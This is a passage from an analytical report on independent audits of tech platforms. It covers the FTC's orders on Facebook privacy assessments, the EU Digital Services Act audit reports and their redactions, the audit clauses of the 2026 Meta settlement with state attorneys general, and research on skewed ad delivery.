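CBS News and MIT Technology Review both noted that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about the most important privacy incident of the period. If it had, PwC's favourable opinion is hard to understand. PwC had also come close to identifying a related weakness in its first report, in 2013. Facebook required phone makers to be certified before they could access its users' data, but it gave PwC little evidence that it checked their claims. PwC recorded this as a caveat and still gave a favourable opinion.

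### What the new order changed

The $5 billion settlement of July 2019 set tougher terms, which took effect the following April under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The assessor may no longer base any finding primarily on management's assertions. The assessor must also list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each assessment, explain why that evidence is sufficient, and identify any gaps or weaknesses in the programme.

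Facebook must also disclose every material fact to the assessor. If it confirms that an outside company or developer has misused the data of 500 or more users in breach of its terms, it must report the misuse to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. This rule would have required Facebook to tell its assessor about a case like Cambridge Analytica once it had confirmed the misuse. The order's privacy programme and assessments also cover WhatsApp, which Facebook owned.

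Facebook still selects the assessor, but a committee of independent directors and an FTC official must both approve the choice. Facebook can't dismiss the assessor without approval from a majority of that committee. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present. These terms make it harder for Facebook to punish a critical assessor.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order. It stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and its report included a section on gaps and weaknesses. As described, this improves on PwC's approach. But MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found that the released version blacks out the number of documents, so the public can't judge how much evidence Protiviti reviewed.

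### Privilege, secrets, privacy and security

Companies commonly give four reasons for refusing an auditor's request. Each can be legitimate, but a company can also use it to hide something embarrassing, so access clauses like those in the 2026 judgment on Meta need a procedure for deciding whether a refusal is justified.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. The FTC's order lets Facebook withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of privilege, but the assessor can't use privilege or trade secrecy to keep its own documents from the FTC. This helps enforcement, but it gives Facebook a reason to claim privilege before a document reaches the assessor. The company could list each document it withholds, with the date, author and general subject, and a neutral lawyer could settle disputes. The company should still hand over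 the underlying facts. A lawyer's advice about a failed safety test may be privileged, but the company shouldn't be able to hide the test results by sending them to a lawyer.

Auditors can often test a model while its weights stay on the company's servers, which helps protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Some results could still help an outsider reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to a request and have someone else decide. For work that needs more freedom, auditors can use a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger to secrets than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

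User privacy is a stronger objection, since the users haven't agreed to let an auditor read their messages. The Cambridge Analytica data also left Facebook through access the company had given to an outsider. Hurel and colleagues mention two safeguards: collecting no more data than the test requires, and differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error to results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. An auditor who needs a failure rate can write the query, have it run inside the company and receive only totals. But the added error can make figures for small groups unreliable, and the auditor can't tell from totals why a conversation went wrong. To find out, the auditor could read a sample of conversations on site, with names and other identifying details removed. The auditor should draw the sample, because a company that chooses the conversations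 can leave out the worst ones.

Security measures can interfere with the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging the auditor's sessions and having the developer review patterns in the queries, which would help catch a thief but would also show the developer the test questions. One solution is to give the logs to a security team that has no contact with the people training the model, and to keep the content of the questions sealed until testing ends or an alarm goes off. The auditor should then hold back some questions for the next audit.

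## Reporting the result: opinions, redactions and publication

Most people who rely on an audit never see the evidence behind it, so they depend on what the auditor wrote and how much of it they are allowed to read. The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful test of how well this works, because since 2024 it has required the largest platforms and search engines to publish an audit report every year.

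### What a reader needs to know

Suppose an auditor reports that a platform answers users' complaints promptly. To judge that finding, a reader needs to know what counts as prompt, and which services and months the auditor covered. The reader also needs to know how many complaints the auditor checked, who picked them, how many answers were late, and whether the company refused to hand anything over. The auditor should also state how confident they are in the conclusion, who paid for the work and how much, and what other ties they have to the company.

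The European Commission's audit rules require most of this. The auditor must give the criteria, the tests, a materiality threshold and the reasons for the sample size. The threshold is the amount of error the auditor will tolerate before the conclusion changes. If 6 of 200 answers were late, it determines whether 3% is a failure. The auditor must also name the team, declare its interests and attach the agreement with the company. The public learns the fee only if that agreement states it and the company doesn't redact it.

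### Levels of assurance and types of opinion

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state that the company met the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest a failing. In the complaints example, an auditor might time the answers to 300 randomly chosen complaints for reasonable assurance, but only interview the manager and review monthly averages for limited assurance. The EU requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as "high but not absolute" without giving a percentage.

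The auditor's opinion is a separate matter from the level of assurance. Accountants use four types, which don't map neatly onto the EU's labels:

| Type of opinion | What it means | EU label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | The company met the criterion in all important respects | Positive, or positive with comments |
| Qualified | The company met the criterion except on a stated point, or the auditor lacked evidence on that point | None of its own; auditors have used "negative" |
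| Adverse | The failings are too serious or widespread for an exception to cover | Negative |
| Withheld (a disclaimer) | The auditor lacked the evidence to decide | No conclusion, with an explanation |

The European Commission intended the "positive with comments" opinion for companies that comply but could improve, for example by tightening a benchmark. An auditor who finds a breach shouldn't give that opinion.

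The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation, then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any one of those conclusions is negative. A platform with 75 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have a 0.94⁷⁵, or about 1%, chance of avoiding a negative opinion. Real failings tend to cluster, which raises that chance. But a platform with one late notice still gets the same overall opinion as a platform with thirty serious breaches, so the conclusions on individual obligations are more informative.

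### From the auditor's desk to the public

The report passes through several hands:

1. The auditor gives the company the complete report.
2. The company sends it to the European Commission and to the regulator in the country where the company is based.
3. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has one month to adopt an implementation report. It must describe how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify refusing and set out any alternative measures.
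4. The company publishes the audit report, the implementation report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit. It may redact them first.

The implementation report is the Act's version of a corrective action plan, but a company can comply by explaining why it won't make changes. Google covers five services in one implementation report. The auditor may not check the promised changes right away. In its report on X, the audit firm BDO gave no assurance on X's implementation report, so readers have to wait for the next audit to find out whether the changes worked.

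### What the three rounds found

KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the audits in 2024, and many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received negative opinions, meaning qualified or adverse ones. The exception was Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

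KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the negative share for 2024 at 84%, which would be 16 of 19. The difference may come from services whose auditors gave no overall opinion. Of the 23 services KPMG counted for 2025, 19 received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion, one a positive opinion with comments, and two no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports by that December.

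Two researchers examined individual reports more closely: Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, and Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Together with the counts from KPMG and Compact, their work gives these results for six services:

| Service | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions | No overall opinion |
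| TikTok | KPMG gave no conclusion on 6 provisions | Negative |
| X | Negative, including on its duties to assess and reduce risks | Negative, because of open investigations |
| Snapchat | At least one negative conclusion | Positive with comments |
| Wikipedia | No negative conclusions | The highest share of negative conclusions of any service |
| Stripchat | Not yet audited | Positive |

KPMG, itself TikTok's auditor, describes a steady improvement across all obligations, with positive conclusions rising from 72% to 79% and negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. But these percentages exclude withheld conclusions, which made up as much as 20% of the total at one service. Some of the improvement may come from auditors withholding conclusions on the hardest questions. For example, if an auditor reaches 80 conclusions, 8 of them negative, and withholds 4 of those 8 the following year, the negative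 share falls from 10% to about 5% even if the platform has changed nothing.

Some results clearly got worse. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found little evidence that the platforms' repairs to their reporting systems had lasted.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December 2026, when some companies had not yet published theirs. Pornhub had again declined to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push users to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace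 as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods worked well enough.

ChatGPT is among the next services to enter the system. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from the end of December (Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, its first audit report should be complete by about the end of 2027 and public by the following March.

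### Auditors who wait for the regulator

The most serious gaps in these reports are on subjects that the Commission is investigating. EY argued that it could not reach a conclusion because the Commission might hold important evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen. An industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases. In 2026 KPMG withheld conclusions on subjects including TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte withheld them on parts of its audit of Shein.

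Holznagel objects that the Act doesn't let auditors skip a provision because a regulator is investigating compliance with it. EY also could not attribute the omission to Facebook, since it wrote that the company had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The rules allow auditors to give no conclusion if they explain why, but these auditors' reasoning would excuse them from almost any difficult judgement. An auditor never has all the evidence, which is why the law requires high, rather than absolute, assurance. The rules also require auditors to test more when outside signs point to a problem, and an official investigation is surely such a sign.

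FTI showed in 2024 that an auditor could reach a conclusion about a company while the company was under investigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, but FTI still examined how X assessed and reduced the risks of its service, and found basic gaps. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up with limited reach purely as a protection, and did not consider that those posts might cause harm.

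X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, whose *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the main ones on which FTI had criticised X. BDO wrote that its overall opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. It called the opinion "Negative" (Qualified), although KPMG found no negative conclusion on any individual obligation. EY gave Facebook no overall opinion for much the same reason, so readers can't safely compare the two labels.

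The provisions BDO did not test included those covering X's public library of advertisements, so its audit would not have revealed problems with the library. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency duties, partly because the library lacked essential data and was hard to access.

A change of auditor doesn't always help the company. AliExpress also replaced its first auditor, KPMG, which had withheld conclusions on how AliExpress handled risk. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which openly criticised the company.

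### What the auditors actually tested

Holznagel also criticizes the conclusions that auditors did reach. EY mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where Facebook had them. Facebook defined a "timely" answer to a complaint as one within 72 hours. It would restrict a user for frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for only 24 hours. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY had little room to call a definition too weak. BDO likewise left the interpretations and benchmarks to X.

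This can hide a failing completely. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY had not considered whether the choice needed to last, and its report did not mention the problem.

The tests look limited. EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission", and found that Facebook had sent a receipt. If that means one submission, a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing. For 14 duties, BDO examined the design of X's procedures but did not test X's compliance in practice, because X had reported no occasion to apply them. These duties included suspending users who frequently post plainly illegal content. It is surprising that a network of X's size reported no such case in ten months.

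EY also stated that it gave no form of assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. It looked at some code and documentation to check that YouTube's public description of its recommendations was accurate. KPMG found that negative conclusions on recommendation systems had disappeared by 2025, but those conclusions also concerned rules on explaining the systems and offering alternatives. Neither result shows that a feed is safe for its users.

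KPMG argues in its defence that the duties to assess and reduce risks are broad, that companies and auditors interpret them subjectively, and that the Commission should give more guidance. That is a fair point, but auditors are free to comment on a weak benchmark, and FTI was more specific under the same law. For example, it ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions.

### Who may read the report

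The commissioning party has four main choices:

| Who reads what | Advantage | Drawback | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone reads the full report | Outsiders can check the reasoning | It may expose weaknesses or private information | Facebook's civil rights audit |
| Everyone reads a summary | It is short and protects sensitive details | Its author can leave out the worst findings | New York City's hiring audits; the 2026 Meta judgment and the Illinois law also use summaries |
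| Only a regulator reads it | The company has less reason to hide secrets | The public can't tell whether the regulator did anything | EU risk assessments before publication |
| Different readers get different versions | The regulator sees everything and the public sees most of it | Someone has to check what the company removes | EU audit reports |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company decides what to redact from its audit report, and the Commission can challenge those decisions afterwards. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* lists four grounds for a redaction: confidential information, serious security weaknesses, public security, and harm to users. The company must justify every redaction to the regulators, and should black out the text visibly so readers know something is missing. Information counts as confidential only if few people know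 it, its release could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in reading it. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

This test is demanding. The redaction of the document count in Protiviti's assessment of Facebook, which fell under American law, would hardly pass it. Google (2025) labels the public audit of its app store a "Non-Confidential Version", so readers at least know that a fuller one may exist.

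The EU rules forbid the company from interfering with the report but don't specify who may read a draft. A company should be able to correct factual errors, but if only the company sees the draft, it can bargain over the wording in private. It is safer for the auditor to take the company's corrections in writing, publish them with the report and decide the final text. If a court or regulator is involved, it should get the draft when the company does.

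Auditors also need permission to speak after publication. Christo Wilson could tell a reporter that he had not tested whether pymetrics' games worked, which helped prevent a misunderstanding of the good result. BDO, by contrast, restricts use of its report to X and the regulators, and accepts no responsibility to anyone but X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Such terms are common in accounting, but they fit poorly with a law that requires publication so that the public can examine the platforms. A contract should at least let an auditor correct a company that misdescribes the findings.

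### The arguments over confidentiality

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how an auditor got past a chatbot's safeguards could help others do the same, and quotations from users' messages could reveal who wrote them. It is harder to assess whether secrecy makes companies more candid. In September 2023 someone asked the European Commission for X's risk assessment, and the Commission refused. It later told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that early release could discourage companies from including information in their reports. The Commission also argued that early release could undermine its investigations, and that public reactions could interfere with auditors' work and with companies' efforts to carry out recommendations. X published the assessment in November 2024, about 14 months after the request.

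Those are reasons for a delay, and the Commission supports publication once the audit is over. Civil society groups want as much as possible published at that point. CDT's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024) argues that outsiders can't tell whether a risk assessment was more than a "tick box" exercise unless they can see how it influenced the platform's design. Holznagel's work supports their position, since he could criticise Facebook's definitions and EY's contract only because both were in the published report.

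A reasonable rule would require publishing the audit's conclusions, criteria, sample sizes and contract in every case. The company could withhold the details of a security weakness until it has repaired it, and someone outside the company would review the redaction by a set date. Employees' names and users' messages could stay private permanently. The concern that publication discourages candour matters most for interviews with staff, who might lose their jobs for describing a failure, but it is not a good reason to hide whether the company passed.

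### Warning signs in a published report

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, but each should lower a reader's confidence:

- The auditor gives an overall verdict without a result for each requirement, or calculates percentages that leave out withheld conclusions.
- The criteria repeat the law word for word, or come entirely from the company.
- The auditor "inspected" or "inquired" but doesn't give the size of the sample or explain who chose it.
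- The company reports that a duty never arose, although a service of its size would almost certainly have faced it.
- A section on limitations excludes the subject that readers care about most, such as the algorithm.
- The auditor doesn't state whether the company refused any requests for evidence.
- Redactions are invisible, or they cover basic facts such as the number of tests.
- The company changed auditors after a critical report, and the new auditor doesn't follow up the old findings.
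- The company answers a recommendation with a promise to review the matter, but gives no date or measurable result.

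## A court-ordered audit clause by clause: the 2026 judgment on Meta

In their August 2026 settlement, Meta and the states negotiated all the terms of an audit, from the choice of auditor to the contents of the public summary. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in October 2023. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), they claimed that Meta used Facebook and Instagram to ensnare young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Meta disputed the claims and maintained that its actions were reasonable and lawful.

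California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took their case against Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, after more than two years of talks between the two sides. They settled before the fifth day of the trial, according to the law firm Hunton, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Other attorneys general joined the deal, bringing the total to 51 by California's count and 52 by Meta's. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

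Meta agreed to these main changes for users under 18:

- They can spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and can't use either between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- They get no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours by default.
- Meta hides the number of likes and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order.
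- Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.
- Within a year, Meta must have a framework for age assurance (estimating or checking how old users are), which includes finding and removing children under 13.

Meta will also pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to about $17.1 billion if TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026) wrote in November, in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, that the payment had made the headlines. But Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that Meta whistleblowers and others saw the auditor as a key element of the deal.

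Announcements of the terms are not always precise enough to audit against. The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes a ban on showing like counts to teenagers, but Hunton describes hiding the counts as a default that a parent can change. An auditor who applied California's version would fail Meta every time a parent had switched the counts back on.

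### Choosing the auditor

Section III of the settlement agreement, which contains the audit terms, gives Meta and a committee of the states 60 days to agree on an auditor. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* describes the committee as a bipartisan group of no more than six attorney general offices.

Meta and the states have an equal say in choosing the auditor, and each can veto a candidate. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack are therefore only partly right when they write, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, that this will be the first time someone other than Meta has chosen an examiner of its product design. Meta can't appoint a lenient auditor on its own, but it can reject one it expects to be tough. After nearly three years of litigation, the states have strong reason to reject a weak candidate.

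Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on 26 August 2026, and PPC Land reports that the agreement took effect the next day. The 60 days, counted from then, ended on 26 October. Neither side appears to have publicly named an auditor. They may have chosen one without announcing it, but until they identify the firm, outsiders can't check whether it has other business with Meta.

### The work plan

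The auditor follows a written work plan. Meta and the auditor may amend the plan together, and their amendment stands unless the state committee objects within 20 days. Some flexibility makes sense, since Meta will replace features over the years and the committee shouldn't have to approve every small adjustment, but the rule also lets Meta and the auditor change the audit's scope without the committee's approval.

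Suppose Meta and the auditor agree on 18 December to test the overnight block on Instagram only. The committee would have until 7 January to object, with the holidays in between. The states therefore need someone with technical training to read each amendment and keep a running list, because several cuts to the audit could each look harmless but together leave a large gap.

The plan also depends on what the auditor is supposed to judge, and the sources differ on this. The Wisconsin Department of Justice announced that the auditor and the committee would regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the new features. The agreement's clause on the auditor's task refers to implementation, and Hunton and Tech Policy Press summarise it the same way. An audit of implementation alone could find that a feature was fully in place even if it achieved very little.

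At trial, the states confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, over his public promotion of a feature called "Take a Break". According to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. An auditor asked only whether Meta had launched the feature would have answered yes.

The new time limits should reach far more teenagers because they are on by default. But an auditor could confirm that the limits work on Facebook and Instagram without learning whether teenagers sleep more or just switch to another app. Meta's own *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another.

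### Access and the people inside Meta

The auditor has access to Meta's staff and systems, and to the "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications" needed to evaluate Meta's implementation. Under the 2012 privacy order, PwC relied heavily on Facebook's account of its own controls. Raw data would let the new auditor recalculate Meta's figures and look for people missing from them.

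The time limits show why this matters. The agreement protects users whose actual age is 13 to 17, as well as those whom Meta's software predicts to be in that range. Suppose Meta labels 10 million accounts as teenage and the daily limit works on 9.9 million of them, or 99%. If another 2 million teenagers pass as adults and have no limit, the true share is:

9.9 million ÷ 12 million = 82.5%

An auditor who received only Meta's totals would report 99%. To find the other 2 million, the auditor would have to draw a random sample of supposedly adult accounts and check how many belong to teenagers.

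Identifying more of these teenagers requires checking the ages of more adults. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) quotes a clause that treats new users as teenagers if Meta has not assessed their age within 14 days, with a separate set of protections for those who say they are adults. EFF objects that adults may have to undergo age checks, possibly including those who have had accounts for years. An audit of implementation would count those checks as compliance, so it would not determine whether they justify the loss of privacy.

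The auditor has no access to privileged material, and a dispute over a claim of privilege could easily outlast a reporting deadline. In the meantime, the auditor should record what Meta withheld and which conclusion depended on it.

The agreement also protects staff who talk to the auditor. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, provided some of the states' most important evidence. He testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta disclosed. An employee who knows of similar research now has someone to tell without leaving the company or becoming a public whistleblower. The protection may not reassure everyone, since an employee who is passed over for promotion will find it hard to prove that it was retaliation.

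The auditor may communicate freely with the attorneys general and take concerns directly to the committee. This is probably the most useful power in Section III, because the auditor can warn the states as soon as Meta withholds a document or a safeguard fails.

### From draft report to correction

The formal process is slower:

1. After a reporting period closes, the auditor has 30 days to produce a draft.
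2. Meta has 30 days to comment on it.
3. The auditor has another 30 days to issue the final report.
4. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective action plan, and the auditor must approve it. Up to 90 more days can pass before the correction has to begin.

The approval requirement gives this auditor more power than Facebook's civil rights auditors had, and it is stricter than the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets companies refuse if they give reasons. Meta can't satisfy the agreement with a vague plan unless the auditor accepts it.

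Tech Policy Press notes, however, that the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", so much depends on which weaknesses the auditor classes as "material". If the overnight block fails for 2% of teenagers, the auditor could call this a material weakness, which requires a plan, or a minor fault, which leads only to advice. Meta can argue for the milder label in its comments on the draft, unless the work plan already sets a numerical threshold for each requirement.

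Swift writes that the auditor, working with the committee, will decide whether Meta is honouring the settlement. The auditor can make findings on this but can't punish Meta. JURIST reports that the courts that entered the judgments keep the authority to enforce or modify them. Only the participating governments can ask a court to enforce the agreement, although individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

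### Confidentiality and the public summary

The attorneys general receive the auditor's reports, while the public gets an executive summary. According to Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, the summary will describe how far Meta has implemented the agreement and whether it has adopted, or agreed to adopt, the auditor's recommendations. Meta may exclude information that it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential". Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack expect heavy redaction, which especially worries them because the states had accused Meta of burying unfavourable data.

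It is too early to know how much Meta will remove, but the wording would allow it to remove a lot, because almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public. Read literally, the exception could cover the number of teenagers who got round the time limit, the size of the auditor's sample and the reasons for a negative finding. The EU's test for confidential information is much narrower.

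A summary could therefore truthfully state that Meta had implemented most of the terms and agreed to adopt three recommendations, without revealing what had gone wrong. The committee would know more and should object if a summary is misleading, but parents and researchers would have to trust it to do so.

Meta has also promised to set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. This could help outsiders study the effects of the changes, but Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could not find the foundation among the settlement's obligations. If it is not there, Meta could delay or drop it without breaching the agreement.

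The audit doesn't cover the ban on misleading claims about safety, because the agreement doesn't make the auditor responsible for checking Meta's public statements. The National Law Review describes this ban as important for any platform, because the attorneys general can enforce it directly without proving a separate breach of consumer law. But the states would have to notice the problem themselves if an executive again promoted a tool that hardly anyone used.

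### Who pays

Meta pays the auditor's costs, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules, but it can't choose the auditor alone. The audit term also covers five annual reports, so a firm appointed for the whole term wouldn't need Meta's approval again every year. The states should still ask candidates about other business with Meta before approving one, and ask the auditor again during the term.

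### How long a failing could last

The dates below are based on the assumptions that the first reporting year starts on the day the agreement took effect and that Meta and the auditor take all the time they are allowed.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 August 2026 | The agreement takes effect |
| 26 October 2026 | The 60 days for choosing an auditor end |
| 27 February 2027 | The six months for making the product changes end |
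| 27 August 2027 | The first reporting year closes, and the age-assurance framework is due |
| 26 September 2027 | The auditor finishes the draft |
| 26 October 2027 | Meta's time to comment ends |
| 25 November 2027 | The auditor issues the final report |
| 23 February 2028 | Last day for Meta to begin correcting a material weakness |

If the overnight block stopped working for some teenagers on 1 March 2027, the formal process might not require Meta to begin the repair until 359 days later. A 17-year-old affected at the start could be an adult by then. The agreement's deadline is for starting the repair, which might take months more to finish.

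The delay could be longer if a fault appeared early in a reporting year. A fault that appeared on 28 August 2027, the day after the first reporting year closed, would fall into the second year, and Meta might not have to begin correcting it until 23 February 2029, almost 18 months later. If the first reporting year started only when the product changes fell due, its closing date and all the dates after it would be about six months later.

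If Meta took the full year allowed for the age-assurance framework, it would finish on the day the first reporting year closed. The first report could then confirm whether the framework existed, but would offer little evidence of how well it worked. A proper test would have to wait for the second report, due in November 2028.

Several terms allow faster action. The auditor can tell the attorneys general about the broken block in March 2027, without waiting for the draft. The states can then press Meta for a repair or go to court. An employee who notices the fault can tell the auditor, and Meta can repair it without being ordered to. The draft gives Meta about two months' notice before the final report.

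A serious failing will therefore end sooner if the auditor watches the product closely between reports. Annual visits would make the worst dates in the calendar more likely. The work plan could prevent this by requiring monthly figures on the time limits and an immediate alert when a safeguard fails.

### Definitions borrowed from Meta

Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack object that the agreement relies on Meta's own policies. The agreement defines "Age Appropriate Experiences" by the content captured by Meta's setting for ages 13 and over, and "Harmful Experiences" as behaviour that violates Meta's Community Standards. It also requires Meta to protect age-verification data using its own highest privacy and security standards. They fear that employees could comply with the wording of these terms without making real changes.

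This is a serious weakness, because Meta can change its policies. Suppose 10% of teenagers encounter behaviour that breaks the Community Standards, and Meta then deletes a rule that accounts for four of those percentage points. The measured rate would fall to 6%, although teenagers would be seeing the same things. This is plausible, because Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025.

The criticism applies less to the time limits. Meta can't redefine two hours or midnight, and the auditor can measure how long Meta takes to respond to teenagers' reports. Meta has also agreed to maintain, review and improve its existing content protections for teenagers, so weakening a policy might breach the agreement. The auditor could make such a breach easier to detect by saving the policies in force when the agreement began and measuring each year's results against both the old and the new versions.

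Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack point out that teenagers will keep the personalised feed unless they switch to the optional chronological one, and that research has found most people dislike chronological feeds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) calls the settlement an important step forward but would rather limit the personal data that shapes everyone's feed by default. If Meta offers the chronological feed and hardly anyone uses it, the auditor should still find that Meta has complied.

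### Five reports for ten years of obligations

Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor's term ends 120 days after the fifth final report. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Agrees To $17B Settlement In Social Media Addiction Trial* wrongly reported that the auditor would serve for the duration of the agreement. Fortune (2026) was much closer in reporting a five-year term.

On the calendar above, the fifth reporting year would end on 27 August 2031 and the auditor would leave on 24 March 2032. Nobody would have to audit Meta's conduct in the remaining five years. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack think this encourages Meta to wait until it can return to business as usual. Hunton describes the time limits as applying during an initial five-year phase, most of which the audit would cover, so the criticism is stronger for obligations that continue afterwards.

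If the fifth and last report finds a problem, Meta could take up to 90 days to begin correcting it, and the auditor's term ends 30 days after that. The auditor would have little chance to see whether a difficult repair had worked. Meta might also have less reason to fear a negative finding, since the auditor would not report again.

The states could still investigate and go to court after the auditor left. In return for the settlement, however, they released their claims under the federal children's privacy law and similar state laws, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, calls the arrangement a ten-year experiment.

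New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the settlement was weaker than what his state had won. New Mexico had taken Meta to trial separately and obtained a $375 million verdict and a $567 million award to repair the harm. But Swift reports that the state could not get an independent auditor in its court order. The settling states will have an auditor inside Meta who can check its compliance for the first five years. From 2032, they will have to find violations without that access unless they arrange another audit.

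## Measuring whether a required change works: advertising delivery and lending

Any required product change, such as Meta's time limits for teenagers, raises three questions: whether the company made the change, whether the change does what the order specified, and whether the harm fell. The first may be answerable from the company's release records, and the second can be answered by measuring the product. Answering the third requires finding out what happened to the people the change was meant to help, and what would have happened to them without it.

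Two discrimination cases show how an audit can answer one of these questions well and leave another unanswered. In the first, Meta met precise targets for showing housing advertisements more evenly, but the targets allowed it to show the advertisements to fewer people. In the second, a monitor measured the gap in loan approvals directly, but had no agreed rule for deciding whether a fairer model was good enough.

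### Why identical targeting reached different people

The 2019 advertising settlement left ad delivery to Facebook's software, which chooses who in an advertiser's audience sees an advertisement. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it runs an auction based on both the bid and the software's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. If the software predicts that women are twice as likely as men to click, the same bid counts twice as much for women.

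Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested advertising delivery by spending over $8,500 on their own advertisements. They kept the target audience the same and varied the budget, text or image. The share of men among the people who saw one advertisement fell from over 55% with a very low budget to under 45% with a high one. Other advertisers were probably bidding more for women, so a low-budget campaign lost those auctions.

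An ad's image also affected who was shown the ad. The researchers made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square, and delivery still varied with the hidden picture. This suggests that Facebook's software classified images automatically, before it could learn anything from users' clicks.

Delivery was also skewed for job and housing advertisements. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male in the most extreme case, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached one that was about 51% Black. Ali and colleagues measured only their own advertisements and acknowledged that they couldn't say how housing advertisements in general were delivered. Still, their results provided some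 evidence that ad delivery played a part in discrimination, after Facebook had claimed that the US housing department had "no evidence" of this.

### What the 2022 settlement required

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the federal government's first over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

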